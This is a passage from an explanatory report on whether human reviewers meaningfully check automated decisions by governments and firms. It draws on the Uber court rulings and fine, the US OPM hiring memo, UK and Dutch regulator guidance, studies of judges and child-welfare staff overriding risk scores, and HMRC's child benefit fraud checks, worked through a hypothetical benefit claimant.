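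Uber argued that its decisions to block drivers' accounts for suspected fraud were not solely automated, because a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after software flagged it. The lower court had accepted that people were involved, but the appeal judges did not, because Uber had failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* translates the ruling. They also noted the lack of examples or figures for what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

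The court treated the decisions as solely automated because Uber claimed that its Kraków staff had reviewed them but could not document what the reviews achieved. The judges did not have to find that the staff did nothing. Fountain Court (2023), a set of London barristers whose member Jacob Turner assisted the drivers' lawyer, points out that this reversed the lower court's ruling on the issue.

The drivers won information about the decisions, but they did not get their accounts back. The appeal court ruled that Uber could not withhold the explanation as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court assessed each driver separately, finding that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of them but that a fourth had not sufficiently shown this, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK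 Advokati. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a court later found Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers.

The Ola drivers had won part of their argument earlier. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports that the lower court found Ola had subjected workers to automated decision-making. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, believed it was the first court to make such a finding.

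In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The French regulator, which had received the drivers' original complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so the case did not depend on the quality of a review. CNIL lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent ones for low customer ratings, but not permanent dismissals for fraud. Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and EDPB's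 *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that no court has yet given a final ruling.

Reid's agency would be in much the same position as Uber in 2023. Its log contains thousands of confirmations, each with an official's name and a time, but nothing in it shows that anyone opened a payroll record or phoned a claimant. A file note like this would be much better evidence: "Phoned claimant on 11 March. Employer paid 13 weeks of arrears. Proposal rejected."

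### Hiring in the US government

American federal agencies face a similar question under M-25-21, the White House memo on government AI, whose safeguards depend on whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, applied this test to recruitment in a memo of 27 August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026).

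In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. Kupor explains that the independent review matters because it gives the decision a justification of its own. Human oversight alone does not exempt a system, because agencies have to identify what actually justified the decision, regardless of who signed it.

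Suppose an AI tool flags a job applicant as lacking the required two years of accounting experience. One official opens the application, finds 18 months at one firm and nine months at another under a different job title, and records that the applicant qualifies with 27 months. Another official copies "lacks two years' accounting experience" into the file without opening the application. In Kupor's analysis, the AI tool is a principal basis only for the second decision. If officials usually work like the second one, the agency must treat the system as high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step".

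Scores are harder to bring outside the rules, because an official must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. If nobody can review how the AI reached a score, the score is likely to be a principal basis for the decision even if an official certifies it. A more diligent official would not help, because there is nothing to check the score against.

By this standard, the official's confirmation in Reid's case would not count as an independent review, since the only reason on file for stopping her benefit is the program's $910 figure. This is only an analogy, because Kupor's memo covers hiring and M-25-21 does not apply to fixed-rule programs.

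The test is demanding as written, but Kupor also uses his memo to push agencies to work faster. He opens by warning that they may be harming efficiency and quality by failing to adopt AI, and he cites a target of 80 days for the average hire. An official who reads every applicant's full package loses much of the time the tool saved. Kupor does let agencies establish the accuracy of AI outputs by sampling, and he lets officials review how a score came about "in summary form". It is not clear how much of each file an official can skip before the review stops being independent.

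OPM provides a fill-in template for the note an agency sends its chief AI officer when it considers a use not high-impact. The agency then does not have to follow M-25-21's minimum practices for that use. It must still follow other hiring rules, including those on veterans' preference and disability, and keep existing routes for reconsideration open. OPM's memo gives applicants no enforceable rights, and its assessments are OPM's views, not official determinations by the White House budget office.

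### How a reviewer takes an agency outside the rules

In several of these systems, having a human reviewer adds one safeguard but removes others. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) states that Article 22 does not cover a decision if there is meaningful human intervention in the process. Similarly, in British law, if a person was meaningfully involved, Articles 22A to 22D do not require the agency to tell people about the decision or provide another human to reconsider it.

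According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, British employers can either accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards, or redesign the process so that people are meaningfully involved.

After the Court of Justice ruled on credit scores in December 2023, Dutch ministers doubted whether their tax authority could lawfully use software to pick out tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, concluded in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that the tax authority needs no specific law for this kind of risk selection if the person feels the consequences only after a meaningful human intervention. Ten months later, in August 2025, the AP urged the tax authority in *Verzoek tot het maken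 van een plan* (2025) to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22 and other requirements. Relying on human review to avoid the need for a law makes sense only if the reviews are real, and the AP evidently wanted the tax authority to check.

There is a reasonable case for the exit. Officials use software for nearly everything, so a law that treated every decision involving a computer as automated would cover most of what a government does. People can already challenge officials' decisions through ordinary appeals. The exit also rewards agencies for conducting a proper review before they act, which is better for the claimant than a right to complain afterwards.

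It also rewards a cheaper imitation. Suppose the housing agency's program produces 2,000 proposals a month and the agency operates under British law:

| What the agency does | Staff time for checking | What Reid gets |
|---|---|---|
| An official properly reviews each proposal for ten minutes | About 333 hours a month | Probably a correct decision |
| The program stops benefits alone | Only the cases in which someone asks for a person | Wrong decision, but rights to information, to respond, to human intervention and to contest it |
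| An official presses "confirm" after 30 seconds | About 17 hours a month | Wrong decision, and the agency denies that she has those rights |

The last row is the worst for Reid, who would have been better off if no official had handled her case. She would still have her ordinary appeal, but the agency would refuse her the other safeguards on the grounds that an official was involved, even though that official checked nothing.

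A public agency has more to gain from adding a nominal reviewer under the GDPR, where doing so can seem to remove the need to get a statute passed. In Britain, most full automation no longer needs a statute, so the agency avoids only the work of providing the safeguards.

The ICO's draft may give agencies another way to avoid the rules, even with no reviewer. It distinguishes a system that evaluates personal information from one that merely applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards. In the second case, the ICO considers that the person who set the rule made the decision. The housing agency could argue that its program only applies the $700 limit. Reid would reply that the program also analyzed her personal information, because it had to work out which weeks her pay belonged to. But a person also wrote the instruction to divide by four.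 The draft lists refusing benefits and housing support among decisions with a legal effect, yet its worked example of an automated benefit decision involves profiling. The final guidance needs to address the agency's argument, because if it succeeded, it would also put averaging of the kind used in Robodebt outside the rules.

### Testing the regulators' answer

Under the regulators' reading of the law, an agency cannot avoid the safeguards for solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. If the official's part was a token gesture, the decision remains solely automated, and the agency has broken the law by withholding the safeguards. Kupor takes the same approach when he tells agencies to treat a system as high-impact if officials merely ratify its output. The Amsterdam appeal judges showed that a court can enforce the regulators' reading.

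Enforcement depends on someone finding out, because the agency itself first judges whether its officials are meaningfully involved. If it concludes that they are, it will not send the notice that would tell Reid she can ask for a person. Nothing in her letter shows that the official saw only $910. Even people who have the right may not use it. PPC Land cites a survey published by the AP in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in.

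The Uber cases also took years and needed determined claimants. The drivers first lost on the question of human involvement, then won on appeal. A human rights organisation complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the fine came six years later, after Uber had stopped the practice. A tenant who has lost $210 a week cannot wait that long, and few tenants would sue to learn how a program divides their wages.

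The ICO's research suggests that the problem is common. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, reports evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". The ICO also talked to a selection of employers about recruitment software and concluded that they needed to involve people more consistently, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). Employers who involve people in only some cases will be making solely automated decisions in the rest, perhaps without knowing it.

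Better records would make the regulators' answer more effective. If an agency had to record what the official looked at in each case and why the official agreed, a court or ombudsman could examine a sample without relying on the agency's description. But officials can fill in such notes mechanically too. Kupor anticipates this for adverse recommendations and treats the AI's output as the justification for the decision if the official's recorded reason only repeats the AI's.

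Lawmakers could also make less depend on whether a review is real by extending the rules to programs that help an official decide, as Australia's disclosure duty and Canada's directive do. An agency in either country may still overstate how thorough its reviews are, but it gains less by doing so.

Experiments on how reviewers behave give reason to expect that even an official who has all five elements may press "confirm" out of habit. The AP therefore looks at whether reviewers overrule the program when they should, as well as whether they are allowed to. Its draft suggests counting how often they reject the program's output and planting false outputs to see if they notice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). The housing agency could try this next week by adding twenty invented claimants with back pay to the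 morning list, with no payments depending on them. If officials confirmed all twenty, the agency would know that its review was nominal. It would also have evidence that it owes claimants the safeguards it has been withholding, which gives agencies with weak review a reason to avoid the test.

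## How people behave when they review a program's output

A law can require an agency to give its reviewers authority, competence, evidence and time, but whether they then catch mistakes is a factual question. Researchers have studied it among judges and child-welfare staff in the United States and among recruiters and bankers in Europe. None of the studies below tested officials checking a benefit payment, so applying them to Reid's agency requires some inference.

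### Green's case against human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that people cannot do what laws requiring human oversight ask of them. He collected 41 documents that mandate or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents concerning American risk scores used in criminal courts and child protection. The article appeared in a law journal in 2022, so the experiments it relies on predate today's chatbots.

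Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, which gives agencies a reason to add a nominal reviewer. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" involvement, which in practice means a reviewer must be able to overrule the program, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

Green found evidence against the hope that people will review a program's output well if they can overrule it, are given explanations of it, or are trained or told to check it. American judges can overrule risk scores, and they frequently do so to detain people the score would have released. In several experiments, explaining a program's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong results more. People also kept deferring to automated systems after training and after explicit instructions to check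 them.

Green also argues that a policy of human oversight can hide who is most responsible for an error. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers who followed it. The housing agency could similarly discipline the official who pressed "confirm", although somebody more senior had decided that the screen would show only $910.

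Later field evidence supports only part of the claim that reviewers perform badly, but Green's claim about blame does not depend on how well they perform.

### Accepting a wrong result

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's output without enough checking. Psychologists call it a commission error when someone acts on a wrong result despite evidence against it, and an omission error when someone fails to act because the program raised no alarm. The official in Reid's case would have made a commission error by seeing $3,640 beside her usual $2,080 and confirming anyway. A fraud officer who had payslips showing a tenant over the limit would have made an omission error by ignoring them because the program had not flagged the tenant.

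People who review a program's output can greatly overestimate how often it is right. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Reviewing can also be harder than the work the program took over. An agency usually adopts a program because it outperforms the staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Staff who no longer do the calculation themselves may also lose the skill they need to check it.

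In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers notice discriminatory advice. They had 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some recommendations came from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals followed both systems equally often, which suggests that they did not spot the discrimination, and their oversight did not prevent it.

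EU Policy Lab (2024), an account from the Commission unit that ran the project, reported that participants largely ignored the advice. They failed to tell good advice from bad, and people can fail at this whether they reject most recommendations or accept them all. The fair system did reduce gender bias, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), but participants' own prejudices still affected their choices.

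Reviewers may miss discrimination partly because they look at one case at a time. Each rejection can seem plausible to a recruiter, and the discrimination may show up only across hundreds of them. An analyst with the totals could find it without reading any applications. The experiment covered hiring and lending, so it does not show how often government officials would miss discrimination in their own field.

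The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly considers that merely adding a human reviewer is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because organisations implement oversight badly or the reviewer lacks control over the system.

### People and AI together

Whether a reviewer helps depends on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of people alone and AI alone.

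Suppose officials working alone decide 70 claims in 100 correctly, and a program working alone decides 85 correctly. Officials who see the program's answers might decide 80 correctly. They do better than they would alone, but they also replace some of the program's correct answers with wrong ones. The rise from 70 to 80 should matter to an agency that is not allowed to let the program decide alone. If the agency is allowed to, it has to justify paying officials for a review that reduces correct decisions from 85 to 80.

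People and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than AI, but worse than AI alone on tasks where AI was better.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published an analysis limited to generative AI, based almost entirely on newer studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 measurements from 420 of them. People using generative AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, although only 171 of the measurements allowed that comparison.

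People gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, and when the AI explained its answer. The finding about explanations fits poorly with Green's evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas for future experiments, because the studies that offered explanations may have differed in other ways. Their results also combine measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

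This is a weak basis for judging government work. In the OAIC's hypothetical example, aged-care staff read a chatbot's summary of an applicant and its recommendation. The average result suggests that they would decide better with the chatbot than without it, but it does not show how often they would notice that the summary had left out a diagnosis.

### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong score

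A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced unusually direct evidence on whether officials catch errors. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that uses government records to estimate the risk to the child. If the score for the child's risk of ending up in care is 18 or higher, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

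For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

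Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score made investigation the default, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, the hotline staff did not follow the tool blindly. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. So the hotline staff had done more than reproduce what a working tool would have shown them, because they had found families whom another official, after a visit, also thought needed help.

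Staff were much less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases the screen marked for default investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that staff discounted exaggerated risks. This matters for Reid because the $910 was also an error against the person concerned. An unnecessary investigation burdens a family, but a hotline worker may reasonably be more afraid of missing an abused child.

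The study's findings are limited because it was retrospective, most of the errors were small, and the errors were not randomly assigned. The researchers could not test which features of the job helped staff, but they suggest several. Staff still had the phone call and the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had time to check these sources, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who joined later might be less able to decide without the score.

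### Judges who overrule a score

Most of the evidence that overriding a program's output can go wrong comes from bail decisions by American judges. Many of these judges see a recommendation and a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose which cases came to the judge with the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this experiment. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5% when the judge did. The proportion of wrong decisions did not change.

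Following the tool would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These are interim results, and the researchers used them mainly to demonstrate their method.

The pattern was reversed in Utah, where judges were harsher than the same tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial covering 9,855 cases in four counties. In 52.7% of cases without the tool, judges imposed cash bail when it would have recommended release. With the tool, the share was 46.1%. The recommendations therefore made judges slightly more lenient but left most of the disagreement in place.

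Utah's judges worked only from files containing the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer and any criminal history the judge looked up. They heard nothing from the defendant or a lawyer, so disagreement on this scale is unlikely to come from anything they learned by meeting the person. But the disagreement does not prove that the judges were wrong. Among defendants the tool would have released, police rearrested 14.0% of those given cash bail without the tool, and 9.8% of those released. Judges may have identified the riskier people, or bail itself may have done harm, and Imai and colleagues warn that the raw figures are not enough to tell which.

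The strongest evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release someone and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one, so the researchers held leniency constant. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 83 it rated lowest-risk. Nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from judges who released more people. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

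By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The results from Wisconsin and this city seem to conflict, since the judge did better than the tool in Wisconsin and most judges did worse in the city. Part of the difference may come from how the studies compared them. Wisconsin's tool recommended bail too readily, and that comparison counted this against it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. An algorithm can rank people well even if its designers set the threshold for detention in the wrong place.

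Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges' use of risk scores in criminal courts and found modest effects, frequent overrides and little sign of over-reliance, or automation bias. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Their review covers only a few tools, mostly in the United States, and they did not search the literature systematically. Judges also have high status and are used to trusting their own judgement, so a junior benefits official with a queue of proposed decisions to review may behave quite differently.

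### Why reviewers accept or reject a result

Reviewers may accept advice that fits what they already believe and resist the rest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in their work on public-sector decisions. Suppose two tenants each have an 82% risk score. An official who expects immigrants to cheat may accept the score of the tenant with a foreign name and look for reasons to doubt the other. If the official then overrides the second score, a human has reviewed both cases, but the review has added a bias that the scores did not have.

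Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants in Virginia were more likely to get a longer sentence than the tool recommended. Green cites other studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This pattern is not inevitable, however. In Allegheny County, the tool's introduction did not clearly widen or narrow the racial gap in investigations.

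Reviewers also have a reason to agree with a program because they expect less blame for a mistake if they followed its output than if they overrode it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge.

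In that case, protection from blame led judges to release more people. Public pressure can have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

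Accountability can also make people check more carefully, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experimental evidence that it reduces automation bias. Its effect depends on which mistakes a reviewer must answer for. Voters are likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but not about a detained one who would have caused no trouble. If managers at the housing agency ask officials to explain only overpayments, "confirm" is always the safe choice for those officials.

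Experiments cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues also link time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on automated advice. An official with a minute for each proposal has no time to call the claimant. None of the field studies above varied caseloads, so they cannot show how many more errors officials would catch if they had half as many proposals to review.

Reid's official could have stopped her benefit even without prejudice, fear or time pressure, because nothing on the screen was visibly wrong. Even a diligent official could not have corrected $910 to $640 without the payslips or a conversation with Reid.

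### When a person's knowledge tips the balance

A reviewer can improve on a program by using information the program lacks, but only if that information is relevant. Among the 62 judges, good and bad ones overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not use.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court. They also became stricter towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges relied more on relevant warning signs in the file. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker group put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race, while the better group put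 more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

How reviewers respond to a program's output also depends on the kind of question it answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish questions whose answers people could in principle know, such as what fault an aircraft has, from forecasts of what somebody will do. Much of the research on automation bias concerns the first kind, while research on people who ignore algorithms mostly concerns forecasts. All forecasting methods are sometimes wrong, so a judge who sees a defendant rated low-risk reoffend learns little about whether the score was sound.

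An official can use Reid's payslips to check whether she earned more than $700 a week. The bail studies are a poor guide to how well an official could do this, because checking past earnings requires no prediction. The danger at her agency is the same one pilots face, that officials will not look because the system seems reliable.

The 82% score falls between these cases, because officials can find out whether the claim contains an error only by investigating it. If they instead lower the scores of tenants who seem honest, they are likely to repeat the weaker judges' mistakes.

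A reviewer can gain the missing knowledge during the review. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, officials learned new facts by talking to job seekers, whereas the Utah judges had only the file.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green's alternative is to make agencies justify a program before they use it, instead of allowing it on condition that a person is involved. An agency would first write a report on whether the program is suitable at all. Some uses would be off limits whatever the safeguards, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the program is:

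| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy program** | The program decides most or all cases, perhaps under light supervision | People decide, with the program's help only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy program** | People decide, with the program's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Reid's agency belongs in the lower left because applying the $700 limit requires no discretion, but the program is unreliable on back pay. If the agency corrected the payroll data and showed that the results were accurate, it would move to the upper left, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

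If the agency wants people and the program to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions and that reviewers can do what the agency says they do. Green suggests starting with laboratory tests on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then testing the officials who will do the work. The agency would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the program started. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Once the program was running, the agency would keep monitoring how reviewers behave.

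This would have helped Reid, more by forcing her agency to run the test with invented claimants than through a council's vote. The agency now has a reason to avoid that test.

A test with invented cases covers only the errors its designers thought of. If every invented claimant had steady wages, the officials would pass even if the system mishandled back pay. Real caseloads contain mistakes that nobody predicted, as Allegheny County found. Staff may also behave differently when a case is real. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point about laboratory studies of child protection, and add that deliberately showing staff wrong scores in real cases would be unethical.

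An average result can also mislead. A test of the 62 judges as a group would have shown that human discretion did harm, but this was false for about six of them. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, the researchers could estimate how many good judges there were but could not reliably identify them. Most agencies will not have better data, so an agency may be able to show that its reviewers do not improve forecasts on average and still not know which reviewers to keep.

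Counting overrides is not enough to monitor reviewers. Green suggests tracking overrides to look for racial disparities, which is useful. But if good and bad judges override equally often, the rate does not show how careful a reviewer is. Guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of solely automated decision-making has the same weakness. An agency could satisfy it by telling officials to reject one proposal in ten, which would add errors where the program was right. The agency needs to check a sample of both confirmations and overrides against the facts, which is much easier for wages than for a defendant's future conduct.

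Green would keep the program out until the agency had shown that it improves human decisions. Under this rule, the Wisconsin county could not have used the scores, which made the judge neither better nor worse. The rule is a sensible default when a wrong decision could make someone lose their home or freedom. The hardest objection to excluding programs that lack this evidence is that unaided officials make mistakes too, and nobody asks them to prove that they are accurate. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people alone did worse on average than people with AI. Holding back a useful program therefore also harms some claimants, who are unlikely to find out.

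A fairer version of the rule would test the existing process by the same standard. The housing agency could give the same 200 past cases, whose correct outcomes are known, to officials alone, to the program alone and to officials using the program. If officials alone wrongly stopped 12 benefits, the program alone 9 and the two together 4, the agency would have a good reason to use both. If the two together also wrongly stopped 9, it would know that adding the officials had not reduced these errors.

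## Staffing and measuring a review process

A test on 200 past cases would show whether officials improve the housing agency's decisions. The agency would still have to staff the review every month and check that it kept working. Suppose the agency now serves a whole country, and its program proposes 10,000 stops a month. All figures about the housing agency in this section are invented.

Suppose 8% of the proposals, or 800, are wrong. Officials catch 240 of these (30%) and wrongly reverse 184 (2%) of the 9,200 correct ones, so they override 424 proposals, or 4.2%. The other 560 wrong stops go out. If each of those tenants waits eleven weeks for the money, as Reid did, together they go without about $1.3 million. The 184 mistakes in tenants' favour cost the agency $38,640 for every week the payments continue.

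The 30% is a guess, but the studies of judges and child-welfare staff give no reason to expect a rate near 100%.

### What a review costs

After leave, training and meetings, an official has about 140 working hours a month. Reviewing 10,000 proposals a month at three minutes each takes 500 hours, which requires about four officials. At 20 minutes each, it takes 3,333 hours and requires about 24. An official can see that $910 is more than $700 in three minutes, but with 20 minutes can also open the payroll record, notice that Reid's pay jumped from $2,080 to $3,640, and phone her.

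Suppose the longer review raises the catch rate from 30% to 70%, which no field study has tested. Officials would then catch 560 wrong stops and miss 240. If staff cost $50 an hour, the larger team costs about $142,000 more a month and catches 320 more errors, at about $440 each. A wrong stop like Reid's deprives a tenant of $2,310. On these figures the larger team is easily worth the money, but the agency pays for the reviewers while tenants bear most of the cost of an error. When the agency repays Reid, its accounts record only money it already owed her.

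DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) sets out the funding British councils receive for thorough reviews of existing housing benefit claims, an average of £30.13 each. Of this, £27.45 pays for the review itself and £2.68 for telling the claimant the outcome and keeping public information up to date. The council must look at all the details and evidence on the claim, seek evidence from the claimant and use any other data it has. The total budget of about £10.3 million pays for some 342,000 reviews. Birmingham's share, listed in DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative funding* (2026), is £191,897.97, enough for 6,369 reviews, or about 530 a month.

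DWP does not say how long each review takes. If council staff cost £25 an hour, £27.45 covers about 66 minutes. At that pace, the housing agency would need 78 officials. Its officials would have less to do in each case, because they would check one proposed stop, not the whole claim. Even so, the price suggests that 20 minutes is a modest allowance.

### What HMRC did when it ran short of staff

In 2024 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays child benefit, began using travel records to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office matched claimants to airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC opened enquiries, suspended the payments at once and asked for proof of residence. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit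 Office, the public spending auditor, HMRC knew from the start that a parent who cancelled a flight could look like one who had left, because airlines record who intends to travel.

In the pilot, experienced compliance staff therefore checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in Britain. According to the National Audit Office, the staff had to allow for gaps in pay, occupational pensions, employers with staff overseas, and company directors, whose payroll entries are weaker evidence of where they live. The check removed 12% of the matches, about 500 people, before anyone lost money. HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries on the rest and found 61% of them ineligible.

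These figures allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. About 1,430 of the people who received an enquiry turned out to be eligible. If the 500 people staff removed were also eligible, the check caught about a quarter of those the data had wrongly picked out. HMRC did not investigate the people it removed, so some may have been living abroad. The check also could not help self-employed people, who do not appear in the payroll system.

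The pilot had 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. Over its ten months, they averaged about 24 enquiries each per month, which left nearly six hours per enquiry if they did nothing else. Establishing where someone lives takes letters, replies and further questions, which is far more work than checking a screen.

HMRC received funding for 180 more counter-fraud staff and expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. A minister gave a different reason, saying that HMRC had left the check out "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025).

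By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. If the check had removed the same share as in the pilot, about 2,900 of those people would have kept their payments. HMRC's chief executive wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that about 14,400 of the 23,700 people whose cases had closed were eligible after all (Marks, 2026). The missing check was only one cause, since HMRC had also started looking at absences over the previous five years instead of one.

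Skipping the review shifted some of the work to answering calls. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about these enquiries between August 2025 and February 2026, almost one for each enquiry. If the housing agency received calls at the same rate and each took ten minutes, it would need about 11 people to answer them, nearly three times as many as it employs to review proposals at three minutes each.

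Operational staff decided to move the check, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff a scheme as planned. If only 12 of the housing agency's 24 reviewers are available one month, its managers can give each proposal ten minutes, or keep the 20 minutes and release only 5,040 proposals. Of the other 4,960, 92% are right, so each week of delay costs about $958,000 in benefits that people should not receive. Twelve more officials would cost $84,000 for the whole month. Hiring is therefore much cheaper, but a manager who cannot hire in time will be under great pressure to shorten the review.

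HMRC capped the caseload when it restarted in March 2026, opening 50 new cases a week at first and 100 from the second half of April. It added extra quality checks and follow-up calls to claimants. It also brought back a payroll check at the start and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything.

### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose a second housing agency has a better program, which is wrong in 3.3% of cases, and better reviewers, who catch 70% of the errors but also reverse 2% of the correct proposals.

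| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed stops | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 800 | 330 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 240 | 231 |
| Correct proposals reversed | 184 | 193 |
| Total overrides | 424 (4.2%) | 424 (4.2%) |
| Share of overrides that are right | 57% | 54% |
| Wrong stops that go out | 560 | 99 |
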